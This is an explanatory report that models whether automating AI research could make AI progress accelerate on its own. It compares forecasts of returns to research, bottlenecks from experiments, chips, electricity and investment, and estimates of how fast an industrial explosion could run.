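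Choosing better experiments would help most when labour can't replace compute. Halving the number of experiments needed for each discovery would have the same effect as doubling experimental compute. If AI achieved this along with the 3.6-fold rise in labour productivity, the example laboratory's research effort would rise 2-fold if σ is zero, 2.6-fold if σ is 0.5 and 2.7-fold if σ is one. Anthropic's tests of research judgement give little reason to assume such a gain yet, since its model rarely improved on researchers' strong decisions.

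Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, so Forethought argues that progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest model, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, because it uses the same gains to make its main model more capable. Davidson accepts that the number of near-frontier experiments has not risen, but he does not think this limits improvements in post-training.

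Suppose the example laboratory's efficiency triples while its chips stay fixed and its labour becomes 3.6 times as productive. If tests at the old level of capability are still useful, the laboratory can run three times as many, and research effort rises by a factor of 3.0 to 3.3 for any σ in the table. If tests have to match the newest model's capability, effort rises by a factor of at most 2.1, and not at all if σ is zero.

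## Working out whether acceleration sustains itself

The 1.9-fold rise in research effort from AI tools gives the example laboratory a lasting lead of about seven months, most of it gained in the first year. If λ and β are both one, efficiency rises 4.8-fold in the first year instead of threefold, then 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. By then the laboratory is almost back to its old speed, because the extra discoveries have used up easier ideas.

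The laboratory needs a new gain every year to stay faster. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by a further 1.9 each year, on top of the usual tripling. Effort then grows 5.7-fold a year, and efficiency growth settles at the same rate, about 1.6 times as fast as before. This growth is steady, and it still depends on the people and chips that the laboratory adds each year. Acceleration sustains itself only if better AI adds enough research effort to keep growth speeding up after the laboratory stops adding people and chips.

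### The condition with fixed computing power

Let φ (phi) be the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by one per cent, with staff and chips fixed. Research effort is then proportional to A^φ. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λφ−β)

The growth rate rises along with A only if λφ is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

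r · φ > 1

This product is the strength of the feedback loop. If AI systems do all the research and need only computing power, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of AI workers, so φ is one. The growth rate then scales as A^(λ−β), and r must exceed one for acceleration to sustain itself. If half of research effort comes from experiments whose resource needs don't fall, φ is about 0.5 when σ is one, and r must exceed two.

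Setting φ to one also assumes that efficiency means how little compute AI systems need to run. Most estimates of r use training efficiency instead. Higher training efficiency lets a company train a better model on the same chips, but does not directly give it more AI workers. Chan and colleagues assume that better models add to research effort in the same proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

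The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If AI took over all the research at the example laboratory without changing its initial pace, the first doubling would take 7.3 months and the second 6.8. It would take ten doublings of efficiency, or 4.6 years, for the pace of progress to double. This growth starts slowly, but it is explosive in the mathematical sense because the curve reaches infinity after about nine years.

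The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r, with λ still at 0.6.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace doubles after | Pace rises tenfold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.87 times | Never (halves in a year) | Never |
| 1 | Same | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.93 times | 4.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 1.4 | 0.89 times | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
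| 2 | 0.81 times | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 3.6 | 0.74 times | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

The starting speed matters too. If full automation immediately made research ten times as fast, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. With r at 1.2, the pace would double again within six months. Even with r at 0.4, where acceleration doesn't sustain itself, efficiency would rise 13-fold in eleven months before progress fell back to its old speed. At the ordinary pace, that rise would take more than two years.

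### Forecasts that start from full automation

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether r is above one for AI software. They collected estimates of how long efficiency takes to double. For image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, they chose a doubling time of six months, which lies between two estimates. One was eight months for training efficiency. The other was 3.6 months for the amount of text a model could process per dollar, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

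Efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so they expect progress to speed up after full automation. They think AI could become dramatically more capable within months on fixed hardware. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4. For language models, using a doubling time of eight months instead of six lowers r by a quarter, which would take the bottom of that range below one.

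In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a model that combines human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as the systems become more efficient. According to Tadepalli, they use a central r of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. For the example laboratory, the pace halves within a year at the bottom of that range and rises tenfold in under two years at the top. The range is too wide to predict much about speed until better data narrow it.

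In a worked example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of training efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. They start from an estimate that software improvements double efficiency every 4.5 months, and calculate that nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast.

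This result depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.43, r is still 1.4, but the same tenfold rise takes about three years. The estimates of r are also uncertain, and two of the three 90% ranges include values below one.

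The example also leaves out limits on computing power and data, which would slow progress, and any immediate jump from a larger workforce, which would speed it up. The jump could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that AI models use about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research work. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and it doesn't cover how many of these AI researchers could find useful experiments to run.

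### Measuring the loop before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough with people still doing much of the work. They split its strength into three factors:

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at one and the third factor at 6.5, assuming that a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency adds as many points as a 2.7-fold rise in training computing power. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

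Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Evidence from that time did not clearly show any benefit to engineers, but in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

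Even this 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is likely an overestimate and covers only the human part of research effort. In the example laboratory, people contribute half of the research effort. The next table applies the fourfold uplift to that half, and then repeats the calculation with Redwood Research's guess of 1.55. The last column uses an r of 2.1, which follows from Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold yearly efficiency gains.

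| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | Loop strength if r is 1 | Loop strength if r is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff uplift applied to all research) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times (staff uplift applied to half) | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 times (Redwood's guess applied to half) | 1.4% | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Only the most generous combination of uplift and r exceeds the threshold of one. The choice of uplift changes the result about sixfold and the choice of r about twofold, so the value of better AI to researchers is the more important unknown. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence on that value.

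The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If research effort had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

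In an experiment that suggests the opposite, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. Human contributors' time cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements for much less money, but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. If this is typical, extra AI labour soon runs out of easy improvements, and the loop weakens as a company spends more on it. However, the result comes from a single run on one task, and later models may keep finding improvements for longer.

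### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli argues that using a single measure of technology treats two different requirements as one. Efficiency is how much work AI systems do per unit of computing power on tasks they can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all. In the standard formula, enough copies of a mediocre AI system can replace an excellent researcher, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

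Improving only efficiency leaves people as the bottleneck, and improving only capability spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, so the slower of the two sets the long-run pace. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must exceed one:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1−σ) × growth of research staff)

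Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses the rate at which longer time horizons shrink the human share of the work, counting only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded one. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to span noisy and partly outdated evidence.

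Of the six inputs, the growth rate of efficiency matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five others would remove 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four estimates behind the central figure vary widely. One, based on the falling price of running open models, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training, is about 1.1-fold.

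The central result is also fragile because Tadepalli measures growth in research effort by staff alone. If effort tripled each year, as it does in the example laboratory when effort includes experiments, efficiency returns would fall to 0.84 and capability returns to about 2.7, and the central estimates would point to a slowdown. Tadepalli lists the model's omission of experimental compute as a major limitation. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, which could understate the acceleration.

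### Allowing for the time between generations

The formulas so far assume that each improvement feeds back immediately. Ord replaces the smooth curve with separate rounds of improvement and calls the length of a round the generation time. A round may take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a new way of training one, and decades for a new chipmaking technology.

If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite period only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that period, and if the gains from those rounds add up without limit.

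For example, suppose that each generation triples the laboratory's efficiency and takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months. The generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many are complete by month 24. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. After 22.5 months, efficiency is 81 times its starting level, and from then on it triples every month, which is 12 times as fast as in the first generation.

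Ord considers such a limit very likely, because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people, continue at a much faster but constant percentage rate, and then level off. This forecast depends most on the shortest achievable generation time. If it were a week instead of a month, growth in the fast phase would be more than four times as fast.

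A few years of rising growth rates would not show whether AI progress was on a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is faster than exponential, but progress that continued in this pattern would never reach infinity. The difference may matter little for policy, since a laboratory whose efficiency triples every month makes a year's ordinary progress each month.

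### Why the forecasts disagree

The forecasts differ partly because they cover different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues calculate what happens after AI takes over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength while people still do much of it. The loop can be too weak to sustain acceleration now but strong enough later, because φ rises as AI takes on more of the work.

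| Forecast | Share of research done by AI | Central result | Input with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | All | Progress probably accelerates | Growth of efficiency compared with researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden | Rising | r of 1.2, with a range on both sides of one | r |
| Chan and colleagues | All | Pace rises tenfold in 17 months | Difference between λ and β |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Current share | 9% per ECI point, against a threshold of 15% | Value of better AI to research |
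| Tadepalli | Rising, never all | Acceleration in 49% of simulations | Growth of efficiency |
| Ord | Rising to all | Fast steady growth after a period of acceleration | Shortest generation time |

Researchers would still disagree about r even if they all forecast the same moment. If r is one, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and φ is also one, full automation brings the loop exactly to the threshold, and any further bottleneck takes it below. Chan and colleagues' r of 1.4 leaves some margin above the threshold. The values differ largely because researchers count different things as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues include chips as well as people, whereas Tadepalli uses staff numbers and Ho and Whitfill use the number of people publishing in a field.

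If the supply of chips is fixed, the forecast depends on the return to research labour alone. Estimates based on headcounts overstate that return because companies were adding computing power at the same time. Chan and colleagues accept that this makes existing estimates of r too high. But they also list reasons the true value might be higher, including gains from post-training that most estimates leave out and the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher could achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

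### Naam's objection

*Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for scepticism. Naam, a technology writer and novelist, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, which he uses to chart the loop's strength, this would put its present strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. That lies between the lower two rows of the earlier table, where the uplift applies to only half of research effort and r is one. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion soon.

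Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that progress shows no runaway acceleration, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially growing resources. Companies may need better AI just to maintain their current speed. If the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2, this last point follows, because progress would slow once staff and chips stopped growing.

The argument about growing resources is weaker than it sounds. Whenever β is above zero, steady progress takes exponentially growing effort, whether r is two or a half. The need for more effort shows that ideas get harder to find, which every forecast in the table already assumes. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on whether AI can supply the extra effort, and we can't tell that from the history of human-led research alone.

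The lack of visible acceleration is better evidence, but only about the present. A loop with a strength of 0.2 can still reach the threshold if AI takes over most of the remaining work. With an r of 1.2 and no shortage of experiments, its strength after full automation would be 1.2, whatever it is now. Naam's estimate is therefore evidence against an explosion that has already begun or is about to, but much weaker evidence about what would follow full automation. He accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data.

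Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic in his introduction to it. He points out that Naam's case rests on many assumptions, and that AI may become superhuman at most tasks even without an explosion. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) also doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on this question.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive at work. This supports a low estimate of how strong the self-improvement loop is now. It doesn't show how quickly the loop would strengthen if developers gave models those abilities.

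### How much room is left

Efficiency can't rise forever, so r must eventually fall below one. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. How far efficiency is from its limit can matter as much as r, because an explosion that starts slowly needs an enormous rise in efficiency before it becomes fast.

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, and the growth formula holds until efficiency reaches a hard ceiling. The table shows how much faster progress is at that point than at the start.

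| Possible further rise in efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.43 | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 10,000 times | 2.5 | 4.8 | 36 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 10 | 219 |

Progress becomes ten times as fast after efficiency rises ten-billion-fold in the first column and about 360-fold in the last. If only a hundredfold improvement is left, none of these exponents would produce a tenfold acceleration unless automation itself brings a large initial jump. Progress would probably also slow well before efficiency reached its limit. In the simplest version of this slowdown, an S-shaped curve, the growth rate has halved by the time efficiency is halfway to its limit.

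Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could not predict some chaotic systems. Progress could stop well below that level, because the best possible neural network might be far worse than some other design, and the best silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may also leave out knowledge that people rarely write down. The process could stall even earlier because the AI systems that start it lack some necessary ability. Forecasters who assume an explosion would end in perfect intelligence ignore these lower ceilings.

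Individual parts of the process also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs chips at 50% of their potential speed, where improving the code can at most double the speed. Because of Amdahl's law, progress can speed up while AI improves the easy parts and then slow down, even if the condition for self-sustaining acceleration held at first.

Language models have become 700 times more efficient since GPT-2, so they had a lot of room to improve, but we can't tell from this how much room is left. Forethought cites a study of algorithms in general, which found that close to half of the classes it examined had almost no efficiency gains over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency at least once a year. AI researchers work on many algorithms at once and can switch to new ones, so the field could keep progressing even if one method reaches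 its limit.

A fixed supply of chips may create another ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training computing power. If a laboratory trains with 1,000 units, raising efficiency from 100 to 1,000 makes its model ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. But they add that researchers may have found methods that work best in large training runs because companies kept making those runs larger. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

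The choice of measure can also create or hide a ceiling. Ord notes that an AI system would have an infinite time horizon if it never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from little data or at work that nobody knows how to score.

### Checking a model of self-sustaining acceleration

Forecasters can use the following checks on a published model or on their own.

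1. Check that staff, chips and outside money stay fixed.
2. Establish whether the result applies now or after full automation. For a result about the present, look for evidence of how much a slightly better AI system raises research effort, since average uplift may be out of date.
3. Compare the inputs behind r with the inputs that will grow. An r based on staff numbers alone is too high if computing power grew as well.
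4. Ask for λ and β separately, because r alone can't give a date. A λ above one needs a reason why doubling the number of researchers would more than double discoveries.
5. Look for an assumed jump at the moment of automation. It may account for most of a dramatic result, and it depends on how many AI workers can do useful research at the same time.
6. Calculate how far efficiency must rise before the predicted speed arrives. If the answer is a factor of billions, the forecast needs an argument that so much improvement is possible.
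7. Set a minimum time for one round of improvement, including training and testing, and see whether the acceleration continues once rounds reach it.
8. Rerun the model with its most influential input at each end of the plausible range. If acceleration sustains itself at one end and fades at the other, report both results and say what measurement would decide between them.

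## Adding chips, factories and investment to the model

The condition r · φ > 1 applies to a laboratory whose chips and budget stay fixed. Real laboratories buy more chips every year, and better AI can help design, make and pay for them. Letting computing power respond to AI progress adds three more feedback loops to the model, each with its own delay.

### Three slower loops

In the chip technology loop, AI helps engineers design chips that do more calculations per dollar, and those chips run more AI workers. A new design has no effect until a plant has manufactured the chip and a data centre has installed it. New ways of making chips take much longer, up to decades according to Ord.

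In the production loop, AI and robots build more chip plants, power stations and robots, which produce and power more AI. This loop needs machines that can do physical work, and each round takes at least as long as building a factory.

In the money loop, AI products earn revenue or attract investment, which the company spends on more chips, staff and data. This loop can be the quickest of the three because investors provide money before the revenue they expect arrives. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates at individual companies. They add that economic growth produces more data, which also improves AI.

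*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, classifies explosions by which of these loops take part.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | Experiments and training runs |
| AI technology | Algorithms and chip technology | Manufacturing and installing new chips |
| Full stack | Algorithms, chip technology and chip production | Building plants, power stations and robots |

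### When weak loops combine

The strength of a single loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually makes chips 0.8% better, and a 1% improvement in chips eventually makes algorithms 1.5% better, then a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 1.2% improvement in algorithms. When separate loops pass through the same quantity, their total strength is the sum of their strengths.

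Suppose that 1% more AI labour improves algorithms enough to add a further 0.6%. This loop's strength of 0.6 is close to the 0.56 in the earlier table for a fourfold uplift and an r of one. The original 1% grows to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5% and then stops. Now suppose that 1% more AI labour also earns enough to buy chips that add 0.5%. Alone, this second loop would turn 1% into 2%. With both loops running, each 1% adds 1.1% in the next round, so every round is bigger than the last and the total grows without limit.

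The slower loop still sets the pace. If the software loop finishes quickly and the chip loop takes two years, the first 1% soon becomes 2.5%. Two years later, the new chips add half of that, or 1.25%, which better algorithms turn into 3.1%. Each two-year round is 25% bigger than the one before, so the extra growth takes about six years to double. If the chip loop took six months instead, doubling would take about a year and a half.

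Adding loops can also count the same gain twice. If staff report a large uplift partly because their company has given them more computing power, that uplift already includes some of the money loop's effect.

### Research sectors that help one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues work out the condition for a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They model several research sectors, such as algorithms, computing hardware and technology in general, each with its own idea production function and its own diminishing returns. The sectors are linked because better algorithms and better hardware both increase the supply of AI labour, which does research in all of them. Higher output also pays for more research and more computing power.

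The condition uses a matrix, or grid, of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage by which new additions to one stock (such as chips or algorithmic efficiency) rise when another stock rises by 1%. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one. This eigenvalue is the percentage by which new additions rise when all the stocks rise together by 1%, in the proportions that the network settles into. If additions rise by more than 1%, they outpace the stocks, so the growth rate goes up.

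Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to an AI industry and reduce it to a sum:

software loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through computing power for research > 1

The middle term does not depend on new algorithms. Better AI raises output, which pays for larger training runs, which produce better AI. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when algorithmic research has stalled.

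In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues put numbers into their model. They need only the share of income that goes to workers, the returns to research in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI takes over. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector of the model, 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and 13% makes growth explosive.

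A simplified calculation shows why the threshold is so low. It uses an r of 1 for algorithms, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other technology, and assumes that workers receive 60% of income. The table shows how much each route would eventually increase AI labour for every 1% of extra AI labour if AI did all the tasks.

| Route back to more AI labour | Return |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 1.0% |
| Better chips | 5.0% |
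| More output to spend on chips | 1.0% |
| Better technology in the rest of the economy | 0.5% |
| Total | 7.5% |

If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, the total strength is 7.5 × f, which passes one when f reaches 13%. Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total. In this calculation, automating a task in chip research contributes five times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten.

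The working paper's main result comes from a simulation in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. In the simplified calculation, this combination has a strength of 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 1.3. Most of that strength comes from software research, so the result depends heavily on the r for software. With an r of 0.6 for algorithms, the same combination would fall just short of the threshold.

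The 13% figure depends even more on chips. The r of 5 comes from four decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, which they can't do forever. If r for chips fell to 2, the threshold in the simplified calculation would rise to 22%.

A more serious weakness is that these calculations set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one, which rules out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues believe bottlenecks matter and would weaken each loop as it runs. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the pace of automation matters more than whether the economy has passed the 13% threshold. An economy just above that threshold might also take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

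### Earlier models of the whole process

Tom Davidson built the forerunner of this model three years earlier. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The model divides the answer into a distance and a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute between those two points, for which Davidson's best guess was 10,000-fold, with anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible. The speed depends on three growth rates:

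growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of computing power per dollar + growth of spending

Davidson first estimated how long the transition would take if AI did nothing to speed it up. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year, so the transition would take eight years. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to 12 years. Letting AI speed up software research, hardware research and the economy cut it to five years. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs at once, the median was three years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

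Some of the fastest results had little to do with AI improving itself. If the largest training run uses a small share of the world's chips, a company can make it much larger by using a bigger share, but this stops working once the share is high. Real growth has also been faster than Davidson's starting assumption. The example laboratory's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, which would cover the 10,000-fold distance in 3.7 years without any acceleration.

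The 2023 model leaves out data and the time between developing an AI system and putting it to use. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes some of the missing delays. One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, another determines which tasks that compute can automate, and a third calculates the resulting output, some of which is reinvested. Because of adjustment costs, doubling the stock of chips in one year costs more than doubling it over three. Users can set upper limits on the efficiency of hardware and software.

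According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, the model shows how an economy could reinvest over a fifth of its yearly output in AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports world growth of 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks, even after allowing for uncertain investors and workers who can't easily change jobs.

The timing of these results deserves little trust. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that the default settings produced 23% growth in world output in 2027, compared with around 3% in recent years. One reason for such results is that *GATE* has a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit and, by default, knows in advance how much automation each unit of computing power will bring. In reality, companies compete, and their investors have to guess how much automation computing power will bring.

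*GATE* has no explicit limits on electricity supply or chipmaking capacity, and it leaves out the cost of data. It also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations, however many chips a company owns. Adding all of these to the model would slow the progress it predicts, while adding AI's effect on research outside AI, which it also leaves out, would speed that progress up.

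### How fast factories could copy themselves

The production loop could eventually be powerful because machines, unlike human workers, can be built by other machines. Trammell and Korinek found that this raises growth dramatically even without automated research. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion. In its account, AI first directs human workers, and later robots build more robots and factories by themselves.

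*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) contains the most detailed estimate of how fast such an explosion would be. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity, ore and machinery it takes to make aluminium. He combined these with records of the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out to calculate the highest rate at which the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything it made.

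To illustrate the method with a single product, suppose a factory system is worth 1.1 years of its own output and 12% of it wears out each year. If all output goes into new factories, the system grows at 1/1.1 − 0.12 = 0.79 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. Binder's full calculation gives almost the same rate when factories run as intensively as they would in a national emergency.

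Construction delays lower this rate, because half-built factories produce nothing. In Binder's longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the average piece of capital sits idle for about half the construction time, since builders install the last parts just before opening. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The doubling time in the one-product example would rise to about 15 months if everything took a year to build, and to about 18 months if it took two years. Delays slow fast growth the most, so they reduce the rate without bringing it to zero.

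Other limits have similarly moderate effects. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Mining poorer ores would cost more, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital for an economy four times the size would use up most oil reserves. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

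Binder assumes that AI can do essentially all human work at a competitive cost, including physical work through robots. A robot is assumed to cost $30,000, so one that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder also assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a number that could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time is still just over two years at current rates of factory use. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but expects them to fall quickly.

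The one-year figure also applies to an economy already made up mostly of mines, power plants and machine factories. Today's economy has many shops and restaurants and few robots. Starting from that mix, Binder finds that total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. For a forecast of AI research over the next two or three years, these slow first doublings matter far more than the faster growth that comes later.

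*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows manufacturers to change their methods, for example by using cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. This estimate is less secure because it combines many uncertain adjustments.

One reader of the first part argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could overbuild the chip sector. That is reasonable for the long run, but it doesn't settle how fast chipmaking can grow from its present size. Binder had not examined the question in detail and said that the data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

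### Chips, electricity and local opposition

Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the world's AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, the same rate as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. They warn that shortages of electricity or capital, or a weak economy, could slow this growth, so the examples below assume 2.5-fold a year.

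The example laboratory's experimental compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so its share of the world's chips is rising. If it starts with 5% and the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, it would own every chip after about five years. If its experimental compute then grew only as fast as the world total, while staff kept doubling each year, research effort would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. If r is one, progress would eventually slow to about three quarters of its old pace. AI would have to raise research effort by a further third every year to prevent the slowdown.

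Electricity supply is harder to expand than chip production. Suppose AI uses 2% of a country's electricity, the computing power of its chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of electricity supports 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. AI's demand for electricity then grows about 1.8-fold a year. Even if total supply doubled in four years, as in Binder's investment boom, AI would need a fifth of it in less than six years and all of it in less than ten. Growth in AI's computing power would have to slow well before then, unless chip efficiency improved much faster.

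Permission to build is another constraint. Local opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers can look for sites elsewhere, and Binder expects automated industry to do the same when one state forbids it. But moving a project takes time, and delays slow the feedback loop. Forecasters could model local opposition as a longer construction time and test how much an extra year changes the result.

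### Whether the economy can pay

Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. Suppose it starts at 1% of world output and the computing power that companies buy grows 2.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before, spending grows about 1.8-fold a year. With the economy growing 5% a year in money terms, AI would take up a fifth of world output, about the share *GATE* arrives at, in just under six years. Economic growth of 20% a year would delay this by only about two years.

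Growth in spending must therefore eventually slow to the growth rate of the economy. In this example, computing power would then grow about 1.5-fold a year, because spending would rise 5% a year and computing would get cheaper. With staff still doubling every year, the example laboratory would eventually progress at about half its usual pace. Investment could keep growing at its old rate only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

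Investors seem to expect large gains. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises an analysis which found that AI companies' investment plans are rational only if productivity in the AI sector rises by about 170%. Sensible investors must therefore expect a rise of about that size, but they may be wrong. If revenue disappoints them, the money loop can run in reverse, as companies cut their orders for chips and research slows.

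Revenue, GDP and investment are different quantities, and the usual error in modelling this loop is to treat them as one. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, economic output can stand for either a country's GDP or one company's revenue, but the strength of the loop differs between the two. Suppose an AI company's revenue rises by $50 billion, and its customers pay for this by spending $40 billion less on other software and services. Total spending rises by only $10 billion. If the company also borrows $100 billion to buy chips, investment rises by twice as much as revenue. If it imports those chips, the purchase adds nothing to its own country's GDP, because GDP excludes imports.

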